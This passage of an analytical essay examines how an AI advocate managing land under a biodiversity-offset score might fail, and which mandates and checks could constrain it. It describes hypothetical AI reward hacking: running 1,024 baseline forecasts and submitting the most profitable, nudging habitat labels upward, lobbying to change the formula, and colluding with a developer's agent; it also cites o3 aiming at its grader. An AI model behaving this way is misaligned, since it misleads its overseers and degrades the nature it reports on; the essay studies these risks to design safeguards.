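Site-by-site forecasts would help, but they would contain errors, and the sites that looked like the best bargains would tend to be those where the forecast exaggerated the risk most. This regressional part of the failure gets worse as the advocate compares more sites. We have high confidence in this prediction for any scheme that credits averted loss at a standard rate. The problem would not arise under England's actual rules, which give no credit for averted losses.

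### Choosing the forecast

If the advocate may also choose how to forecast losses, it will tend to choose a gloomy method, as forest carbon developers often did.

The AI could also benefit from the choice of baseline. *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* simulated developers in a declining region who replaced no more than they destroyed. They could show a short-term net gain compared with the expected decline, but not compared with a fixed starting point.

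A human consultant might try three or four forecasts. If the rules leave five choices open, with four acceptable settings for each, an AI advocate can run all 1,024 combinations and submit the one that earns the most credit. Each setting would be defensible by itself, but for the regulator this is an adversarial failure. This prediction is less certain than the one about the hillside because some systems might report their best estimate even when a higher one would pass.

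### Doubtful labels

Scoring a field takes judgement. *The politics of influence in biodiversity offsetting* (Barral, Ghosh and Corbera, 2025) reviews research showing that developers often prefer metrics that understate their damage or exaggerate their gains, and that assessments leave room to negotiate both figures.

An advocate could exploit the same leeway. Neutral grassland scores 4 units a hectare in poor condition and 8 in moderate condition. If the first survey puts a field just below the border between the two and the next puts it just above, the trust records a gain of 4 units a hectare even though the field has not changed. Over 1,000 hectares, that is 4,000 units, more than 60% of what the advocate would gain by converting the same area of cereals.

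The system could inflate its scores without being dishonest. If engineers train it on the units it reports, training will favour whichever ways of classifying habitat produce more units. A stronger system could keep every label within the range where honest assessors disagree, so an inspector who checked one field would find nothing wrong. Confidence in this prediction is only moderate because a trust can easily take classification away from the system by having someone else do the surveys.

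### Giving up a wood for a forecast

The trust also owns a hectare of old native woodland in moderate condition, worth 12 units. A developer wants to build there and offers enough money to buy three hectares of cereals and turn them into good grassland, which would add 19.2 units. The total would rise by 7.2 units, so the advocate would accept. England's trading rules would require the developer to replace the wood with the same type of woodland, but an instruction simply to maximise the total contains no such rule.

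If only one of the three hectares succeeds, the trust has given up 12 units and gained 6.4, and the wood is already gone. Bekessy, Wintle and colleagues (2010) warn in *The biodiversity bank cannot be a lending bank* that when existing habitat is traded for promised habitat, the offset may never be delivered, and even if it is, the gap in between raises extinction risks. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Biodiversity Offset Multipliers*, Quigley and Harper found that 62.5% of the offsets they assessed in Canada ended in a net loss of habitat productivity.

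The failure is mainly regressional, because an advocate that takes the most promising offers will take many whose forecasts are too optimistic. An advocate that works faster could also sign hundreds of deals before the first grassland matures and the forecasts can be checked. Confidence is moderate because the formula gives full value to existing woods, so most offers would fail the advocate's test, and because a sensible trust might forbid the advocate to sell old woodland at all.

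### Changing the rules

It can be much cheaper to raise the score by changing the formula than by changing the land. If the trust had 10,000 hectares of good neutral grassland and the government raised that habitat's distinctiveness from 4 to 6, the trust's total would immediately rise by 60,000 units.

People with a stake in offsets try to shape the rules. Barral and colleagues report that the French mining industry is represented on environment ministry working groups on offsetting, and that an American banking association has pressed for more consistent rules. Interested parties also promote particular models and datasets, or try to get particular scientists onto expert committees. An AI advocate could answer every consultation and commission a study for each.

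The prediction that the advocate would lobby for a new formula has low confidence because the advocate might have no access to officials. It might also take "units" to mean units under today's formula, so a new formula would gain it nothing. Lobbying would be hard to recognise because a good guardian should tell the government when a score undervalues a habitat. Reporting only the errors that lowered its own total would be suspicious.

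### Which failures need a motive

Developers want to comply as cheaply as possible, while the advocate makes no profit and wants as many units as it can get, so some of the recorded failures should disappear. English builders saved money by leaving out hedges and bat boxes, but the advocate would have no reason to skip work that earns units, as long as the trust counts habitat only after it has grown. If the trust counts promised habitat, the advocate would do better to spend the money on another promise. The advocate might even oppose the exemptions that builders use, because an exempt builder buys no units.

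A faulty score is enough to explain the cases of the uniform grassland, the missing beetles and the cheap hillside. A person who loved nature but trusted the total score would make the same choices. The sale of the wood could result from an optimistic forecast alone, though a developer who knows how the advocate decides can make the sale more likely.

Pessimistic baselines, generous labels and lobbying are different, because they help only someone who gains from a wrong number. Whether the advocate would gain depends on its training. If its makers rewarded it for recorded units, it may have learned to pursue a higher recorded total, which would look much like self-interest even though it has no use for money. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 show that training can push a model towards whatever it predicts its grader will reward, although the attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3 failed.

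A well-trained system might also object to the instruction. In Vaid's experiments, one model reported a faulty programming test every time instead of exploiting it, but those agents had an explicit rule against cheating. Sowing neutral grassland is legal, useful and exactly what the trust asked for. Honesty training should therefore help most with baselines and labels, and least with the most likely failures.

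### Who wants the rules enforced

Walker, Brower and colleagues argue in *Why bartering biodiversity fails* (2009) that better metrics and stricter rules cannot fix offset trading, because too few of the people involved want to apply them. Protecting biodiversity requires detailed measurement, narrow limits on exchange and close supervision, which cost money and make trading harder, since trade needs simple, interchangeable units. Neither the traders nor the officials in charge benefit from these safeguards. Using political theory, Walker and colleagues predict that officials will relax them to let development proceed and that conservation interests will fail to prevent this.

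Evidence from New Zealand fits this prediction. Brown and Penelope report that developers complied with about 65% of requirements overall but only 49% of the most ecologically important ones. The gap might also arise because the important requirements are harder to meet. In England, the government said in 2013 that an offsetting system "must deliver benefits for development", according to *How England got to mandatory biodiversity net gain*, a timeline of the policy. Maron and colleagues add that monitoring and enforcement are a substantial part of the cost of offsets, so those who pay for offsets have a reason to want less of both.

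The argument is too pessimistic if it means that nobody will ever enforce an offset. Ambatovy's lenders made environmental safeguards a condition of finance, and the mine came close to its forest target. England refused credit for averted losses even though developers would have found it convenient. But Ambatovy still supports the underlying point, because its lenders had both a reason to want enforcement and the power to withhold money.

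An AI advocate could be the missing party, the only one with a duty to object. It could read every planning application, attend every hearing and object when a developer failed to plant a hedge. But if the trust gave it a target in units, it would favour generous scoring, as would a developer who needs units to build and an official who wants the houses approved.

### Better data and more hands

Some failures came from ignorance or a shortage of staff, and AI could reduce both. English councils struggled to check whether builders had planted what they promised. Minnesota stopped recording the condition of its wetland banks after a few years. Maron and colleagues report that missing files and inconsistent data weaken the US national register of mitigation banks. Software could compare planting plans with photographs or find the gaps in thousands of reports. Cheap repeat surveys would reduce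 the random errors behind regressional failures.

A trial by Earth Genome, an environmental technology group, shows some of the difficulties. It worked with Conservation International and the Nature Tech Collective on an agent that helps people design biodiversity credit projects. They built the agent on GPT-5, interviewed sixteen practitioners or groups, and tested it on a credit project in Peru that experts had already worked through by hand. The first version searched long documents for relevant passages and often gave shallow or mistaken answers. The team then had a model convert each credit standard into a list of short rules with citations, which experts could check. One rule requires a project to cover at least 100,000 hectares.

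The agent came to follow the standards more closely and handled limited tasks well, but it could not manage the whole design process. Earth Genome attributes this mainly to sparse, inconsistent ecological knowledge and a lack of established procedures. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so today's would probably manage more of the process, but they would still lack data from surveys that nobody has done.

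The list of rules could help an honest project avoid mistakes, but it could also help an advocate find the worst project that qualifies. More data would not stop the advocate from planting grassland everywhere, because that choice follows from the formula even when every measurement is correct. Governments might also use AI as a reason to spend less. Doole and colleagues warn that governments may withdraw conservation funding because they expect credit markets to replace it, and expecting AI to watch over nature could similarly lead them to cut inspectors' jobs.

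### Competing advocates

If every river and species had its own advocate, each would compete for land and money. An advocate for beetles would at least notice when an advocate for grassland removed the bare soil. But some species and rivers would be much easier to fund than others. According to Brookings, Tehanu values Rwanda's gorillas at nearly $1.4 billion, about a tenth of the country's GDP, while no beetle has a comparable figure. Barral and colleagues also found a few cases where the prospect of harming charismatic species led developers to shrink their projects considerably.

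Competition would also discourage careful measurement. Doole and colleagues argue that rigorous monitoring makes a credit more expensive, while buyers struggle to tell good credits from bad ones, so careful sellers lose business. Suppose two advocates each receive £1 million and can create 100 real units for every £100,000 they spend on land. One spends it all on land and overestimates its results by 20%, so it reports 1,200 units. The other spends £200,000 on surveys and correctly reports 800. A funder who compares reported units per pound will give the first advocate more money next year. Over several rounds, the funder would favour advocates who overestimate their results, even if they were all sincere.

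Several advocates might also claim the same improvement. If the advocates for the river, the otters and the frogs each reported the same restored marsh, adding up their reports would count one gain three times.

### Bargaining with a developer's agent

A developer could send its own AI agent to negotiate. Barral and colleagues explain that developers start bargaining during the environmental impact assessment, well before anyone discusses offsets, because the choice of criteria affects how much they will owe. An advocate with unlimited patience could do much better than an overworked council officer. If the trust judged its advocate by the compensation it won, the advocate would argue for a high score on the damaged site while the developer's agent argued for a low one, and the dispute might bring out facts that neither side would otherwise volunteer.

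The danger is greater where both sides benefit from the same error. The developer's agent looks for land that scores low and is worth a lot to build on, while the advocate looks for compensation that scores high and costs little. Suppose an old pasture scores 4 units but supports a rare beetle, and the agent offers 10 units of new grassland elsewhere. Both systems improve their results without either having to deceive the other. With more computing power, they could search thousands of possible deals for the ones where they gain most from the formula's mistakes.

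Averted-loss credit would give the advocate and a landowner's agent another way to agree. An invented threat to plough a meadow would let the agent ask a higher price for protecting it and let the advocate claim more credit, so neither would have any reason to question the threat.

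## Objectives and checks that the record supports

A trust could bind its AI advocate to rules that are already in offset policies or that researchers have proposed. These rules could prevent many of the bad deals the AI might make, but all of them have drawbacks, and each addresses only some of the failures.

### Limits on trading

A like-for-like rule, which requires lost habitat to be replaced with the same type, would stop an advocate from swapping an old wood for grassland, but not from turning every cereal field into the same type of grassland, because the rule does not protect cereal fields. The main evaluations of offset schemes do not isolate the effect of such rules, so the case for them rests mostly on logic.

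The drawback of strict like-for-like rules is a shortage of sellers, as in New South Wales, where most types of species credit had never been traded. The OECD reports that South Africa has moved away from such rules towards offsets that serve its wider conservation priorities. This can direct money to the habitats that need it most, but somebody then has to decide which habitats matter more, and developers will want to influence that decision.

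A ban goes further and takes some habitats out of trade. It suits places that nobody can recreate, and it doesn't depend on forecasts that someone could exaggerate. According to the OECD, governments base such limits on how unique a place is, on numerical thresholds of irreplaceability and vulnerability, or on how much of a habitat national policy aims to keep. The limits are not always binding, and some allow exceptions for social or economic benefits. A firm ban will sometimes block a valuable project, and it protects only listed habitats, which may not include overgrown factory land full of rare insects.

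### Replacement before damage

If the new habitat must exist before the old one is destroyed, an advocate cannot trade a wood for an optimistic forecast. This removes much of the regressional failure. It also prevents the backlog that builds up when developers pay into a fund and start work at once. The OECD reports that such funds held at least $7.1 billion in unspent money worldwide in 2017, although the damage had already happened.

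American mitigation banks partly follow this principle of creating habitat in advance, and most of the wetland they created would not have existed otherwise. But the rule ties up money for years, and for a wood that takes decades to mature it amounts to a ban. It also doesn't correct a poor standard, since the American builders who dug permanent ponds could have complied by digging them earlier.

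Many schemes, including England's, use multipliers instead. The OECD found that of 22 offset policies that explain how to measure gains and losses, 19 mention multipliers but only 11 give values. Studies the OECD cites suggest that multipliers would have to be much higher than those in use.

### Fixed targets

Absolute targets avoid crediting offsets for preventing losses that might never have happened, because nobody has to predict what would have happened without the offset. Simmonds, Sonter and colleagues (2019), in *Moving from biodiversity offsets to a target-based approach for ecological compensation*, propose that a government first decide how much of a habitat or species it wants, then use that figure to calculate how much compensation developers owe. The NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Target-based ecological compensation* gives two example targets: 10,000 breeding individuals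 of a threatened species, or half the original extent of a type of vegetation, in good condition.

Where a habitat is at or below its target, developers must create or improve habitat. For each hectare destroyed, they owe

hectares of new habitat = (target − protected area) ÷ unprotected area

Suppose a region has 10,000 hectares of one type of woodland, protects 2,000 of them and wants 14,000 in total. Developers would have to create 1.5 hectares for each hectare they clear (12,000 ÷ 8,000). If they eventually cleared all 8,000 unprotected hectares, they would have created 12,000, which together with the protected 2,000 makes 14,000.

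In this example, each hectare cleared produces a net gain of only half a hectare, so compensation alone would reach the target only after developers had cleared every unprotected hectare of the original woodland. Simmonds and colleagues also expect governments to restore habitat by other means and to deal with unregulated losses. The ratio is a minimum, because it assumes that new habitat succeeds immediately.

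Where a habitat is common and above its target, developers may protect existing habitat instead:

hectares protected = (target − protected area) ÷ (current area − target)

If a region wants to keep 90% of an ecosystem and protects none of it yet, a developer protects nine hectares for each one destroyed. If half of the ecosystem is already protected, the ratio is four to one. Simmonds and colleagues would allow this kind of compensation only in exceptional cases, where the public accepts a limited decline.

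Under an absolute target, an advocate would gain nothing from buying the remote hillside that nobody wanted to clear, but it would also gain nothing from buying the valley woods, where protection would have saved forest. As a partial solution, Simmonds and colleagues propose a transitional period with strict limits, in which protection counts where unregulated clearing is rapid.

The larger weakness is that a government can set an easy target. Simmonds and colleagues want scientific targets that are independent of the compensation scheme. For the same reason, an AI advocate should not choose its own targets. Maron and colleagues report that South Africa, England and Australia's Northern Territory already require absolute outcomes across the damaged and offset sites, but there is little evidence yet on whether such policies achieve more.

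### Registers and inspections

Outsiders can check a trade only if they can find out what was lost, what was promised and what assumptions connect the two. *"Biodiversity Offsetting" in Uganda's Protected Areas* reports that its researchers asked the electricity transmission company and the forestry authority for records of an offset and received none. The environmental assessment they obtained mentioned no baseline study, so nobody could say what the offset was supposed to balance.

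Public registers would help, but the OECD cites an analysis that found only nine such registers worldwide. None held enough data to show whether a scheme had achieved no net loss. Seven omitted the size of the losses, and three did not let readers identify the development involved. An AI advocate could keep complete records with little effort. If it also had to publish every forecast it ran, a reader would notice that it had run 1,024 and submitted the most profitable.

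A register contains only what people report, so somebody also has to visit the sites. When auditors in the German state of Hesse checked compensation measures, they found 42% incomplete or of poor quality and another 17% not carried out. The authorities had checked completion in only 40% of cases. Inspectors can visit just a sample of sites, provided they choose it at random. If one site in ten is false, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false site, even if the advocate manages many thousands.

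Inspections cost money and need people who can identify plants and insects. They also achieve little unless somebody acts on the results. In New South Wales, a critical audit and an independent review led to reforms in 2024 that included public registers of developers' obligations.

### Making a score harder to game

An inspector who measures the wrong thing can still approve a bad site. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) discusses several ways to design measures that are hard to exploit. The paper supports these methods with reasoning and with cases from fields such as education and management, so it is uncertain how well they would work in conservation.

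A trust could keep the measure secret. An advocate that does not know whether inspectors will count plants or beetles has reason to look after both. Manheim warns that people gradually work out a secret measure by seeing what earns rewards, and an AI system trained on a secret score could learn it in the same way. Secrecy also conflicts with a public register, but a trust could hide which sites and species inspectors will check next, then publish the results.

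Randomising the weights makes gaming less effective because the advocate cannot know which measures will count. But random weights do not reflect what matters most, and people may think the system unfair. Unfairness is a serious objection when a landowner's income is at stake, and less serious when the subject is software.

The trust could also decide part of the measure after the fact. If the advocate has cleared the scrub from every field, the judges can give insects more weight that year. Manheim would limit this to part of the measure, such as the weights, because judges with complete freedom can justify whatever they already wanted. Feedback also arrives late, a particular problem with habitats that take decades to grow.

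Diversification, or using several measures, helps only if the new measure covers something the old one omits. Suppose an advocate can either sow a whole field with grass and flowers or leave some scrub and bare ground. Each measure in this invented example runs from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Sow everything | Leave scrub and bare ground |
|---|---|---|
| Plant cover | 95 | 70 |
| Greenness from satellite | 90 | 65 |
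| Ground-living insects | 15 | 60 |
| Average of plant cover and greenness | 92.5 | 67.5 |
| Average of plant cover and insects | 55 | 65 |

If the objective measures only plant cover, the advocate sows everything. Adding a measure of greenness doesn't change that choice, because sowing raises both measures. Manheim makes the same point about schools, where testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat on all the tests. Adding a measure of insects, however, reverses the advocate's choice.

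An average still lets a gain in one measure offset a loss in the other. If the advocate found a way to raise plant cover to 100 with insects at 35, it would score 67.5 and the insects would again be worse off. A minimum level for each measure prevents this, but both versions still leave out anything that neither measure covers.

Manheim also recommends imagining how people would game a measure before adopting it. A trust could ask a second AI system to find the worst plan that satisfies the advocate's instructions, and then the trust could rewrite those instructions. This takes little work and would probably have revealed the grassland problem in an afternoon.

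### Stopping at good enough

AI researchers have proposed remedies that change how a system pursues a score. The simplest is satisficing, accepting a plan once it passes a threshold. In the meadow model, an advocate that stopped when the scored feature reached 50 would stop at the best possible point.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a toy calculation to show when stopping optimisation early helps. A system draws up to 4,096 possible outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. When the score overrates outputs that are rare and bad, drawing more outputs first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10, so stopping early would help. When the score overrates a poor output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start, so no stopping point is better than not optimising.

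England's 10% rule is a realistic test of a threshold, though it tests human developers, who still often meet it with grassland that is easy to create. A threshold limits how far someone pushes the score but doesn't affect how they choose among the plans that pass. It can also encourage complacency, since an advocate that has reached its target has no reason to do more.

### Choosing among ordinary good plans

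Quantilisation is a way to choose among plans that starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that experienced land managers would produce. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it formally. The system ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, in proportion to how common it was in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which apple is bad.

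Suppose managers are equally likely to produce any of 1,000 plans, and the one with the highest score is a disaster because it exploits a mistake in the formula.

| The advocate picks at random from | Chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| The best 100 plans | 1% |
| The best 10 plans | 10% |
| The single best plan | 100% |

Demski and Garrabrant consider quantilising risky because tightening the selection seems to improve performance until the method suddenly fails. Small risks also accumulate, so an advocate that made 100 independent decisions, each with a 1% risk of disaster, would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster. A quantilising system has no special reason to build other systems that quantilise, so an advocate that delegates its work might lose the protection.

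The base distribution matters as much as the fraction. English landowners plant a lot of neutral grassland, so an advocate that imitated them would too. This resembles the toy calculation in which the overrated output was already common.

Quantilisation does not seem to have had a realistic trial in land management. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses quantilising agents that receive false rewards, but it leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it learns. A trust would have to choose a threshold without knowing how many of the best-looking plans were mistakes.

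### Doubt about the goal and steps that cannot be undone

An advocate could also be unsure what it should value. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that plants are the right guide to a field's value and a 30% chance that insects are. Clearing the scrub would gain 10 points if plants are the right guide and lose 30 if insects are. The expected result is 7 − 9 = −2, so the advocate leaves the scrub alone, whereas one certain about plants would clear it. Being unsure also gives the advocate a reason to ask an ecologist before acting.

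Doubt about the objective helps less when an advocate represents a marsh, because the advocate has to learn from people who disagree about what marshes are for. It also doesn't help if every objective the advocate considers omits the same thing. For example, an advocate unsure whether to protect plants or insects could still drain a pond full of newts, because neither objective counts newts.

Setting limits on irreversible action requires less knowledge of the goal. The advocate could change a mowing schedule on its own, but would need permission to fell an old tree or sell land for building. This would stop the sale of the old wood even if the advocate believed the forecast. But waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example when an invasive plant is spreading or a rare one is down to its last few stems. Small steps can also add up to a large one. Mowing one meadow early does little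 lasting harm, but mowing all of them in the same week could wipe out a butterfly population.

Research on both ideas has mostly used formal models and simple simulated worlds. Offset policy provides better evidence for limits on irreversible action, because many schemes allowed permanent damage in return for gains that came late or never came.

### Whether to score nature at all

Some people would keep the score and improve it, because they think nobody notices the loss of unmeasured nature. A numerical goal at least makes an offset's failure visible. Maron and colleagues warn that replacing offsets with something vaguer would help companies make empty environmental claims.

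Developers can also influence the people who exercise discretion. The OECD cites evidence that companies may withhold payment from environmental consultants until they receive a favourable report. If a consultant simply judges a marsh dispensable, an outsider has no calculation to check.

The opposing view is that a trustee should follow duties and expert judgement, and use scores only as evidence. Manheim argues that a mediocre measurement system introduced too early is often far worse than none, and cites research in which civil services performed better when officials had more autonomy. A measure can still serve as a warning that something is wrong, even if it doesn't identify the fault. But measures used as warnings tend to become targets. For example, a reading check in English schools was first used to find struggling pupils and later to grade schools.

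The record supports measuring nature but not rewarding an advocate directly for the result. Researchers could expose the inflated carbon baselines because developers had published their claims in numbers. The problems came from using those numbers to decide automatically who got paid or who could clear a forest.

Expert judgement has a similar weakness if engineers train the advocate to win experts' approval. Approval then becomes the score, and the advocate may learn to aim at it, as o3 did with its grader. Experts therefore need to inspect the land themselves instead of relying on the advocate's reports. Where no independent experts exist, or where developers pay the experts, a crude fixed rule may be safer than anyone's judgement.

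### Two mandates and one quarry

A trust that wanted to maximise a score might write:

> Maximise the total biodiversity units on the trust's land under the official metric. You may buy, sell and manage land for this purpose. Report the total every year.

A trust that wanted to combine prohibitions, several indicators and outside review might write:

> Do not agree to the loss of any habitat on the irreplaceable list. Before any other habitat is lost, replace it with habitat of the same type. Ask the trustees before taking any step that nobody could undo within ten years. Keep plants, insects, birds and water levels each above the minimum the trustees have set. A gain in one does not excuse a shortfall in another. Treat the unit total as evidence, not as your goal. Outside ecologists, whom you neither choose nor pay, will inspect a random sample of sites and every site proposed for development.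 Publish all your forecasts and results.

Suppose a developer wants to build houses in a two-hectare old quarry that the trust owns. The metric classes the quarry as neutral grassland in poor condition, partly because of its scrub and bare ground, and values it at 8 units. A scarce bee nests in one corner. In return, the developer offers to turn four hectares of the trust's cereal fields into neutral grassland in good condition, which would add 25.6 units.

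Under the first mandate, the advocate accepts the deal because the total rises by 17.6 units, though it might ask for a fifth hectare first. It has no reason to look for bees, and it would present the deal as a success in its annual report.

Under the second mandate, the advocate has to consult the trustees, because nobody could undo the building work within ten years. The like-for-like rule would not save the bee, since the quarry and the new field count as the same habitat type under the metric. The outside inspection might save it, because if the ecologist finds the nests in half a hectare of bare ground, the advocate can recommend building on the other 1.5 hectares once the replacement grassland has grown.

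This result is better for the bee, but the developer loses a quarter of the site and may wait ten years for the new grassland unless the trust has already grown some at its own expense.

Nobody seems to have tested such a combined mandate, and it could fail in several ways. The ecologist might visit in the wrong month and miss the bees, or the trustees might consent anyway because they want the money. The advocate might let the insects decline to just above the minimum. Manheim describes a similar case in which airlines began to treat a legal limit on crews' working hours as a target. Trustees could reduce that risk by raising the minimum whenever a population recovers.

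Full review would also waste money on proposals that affect only a bare cereal field. A trust could reasonably allow a quicker procedure for those, but England's experience with self-declared exemptions suggests that someone other than the advocate should decide which fields qualify.
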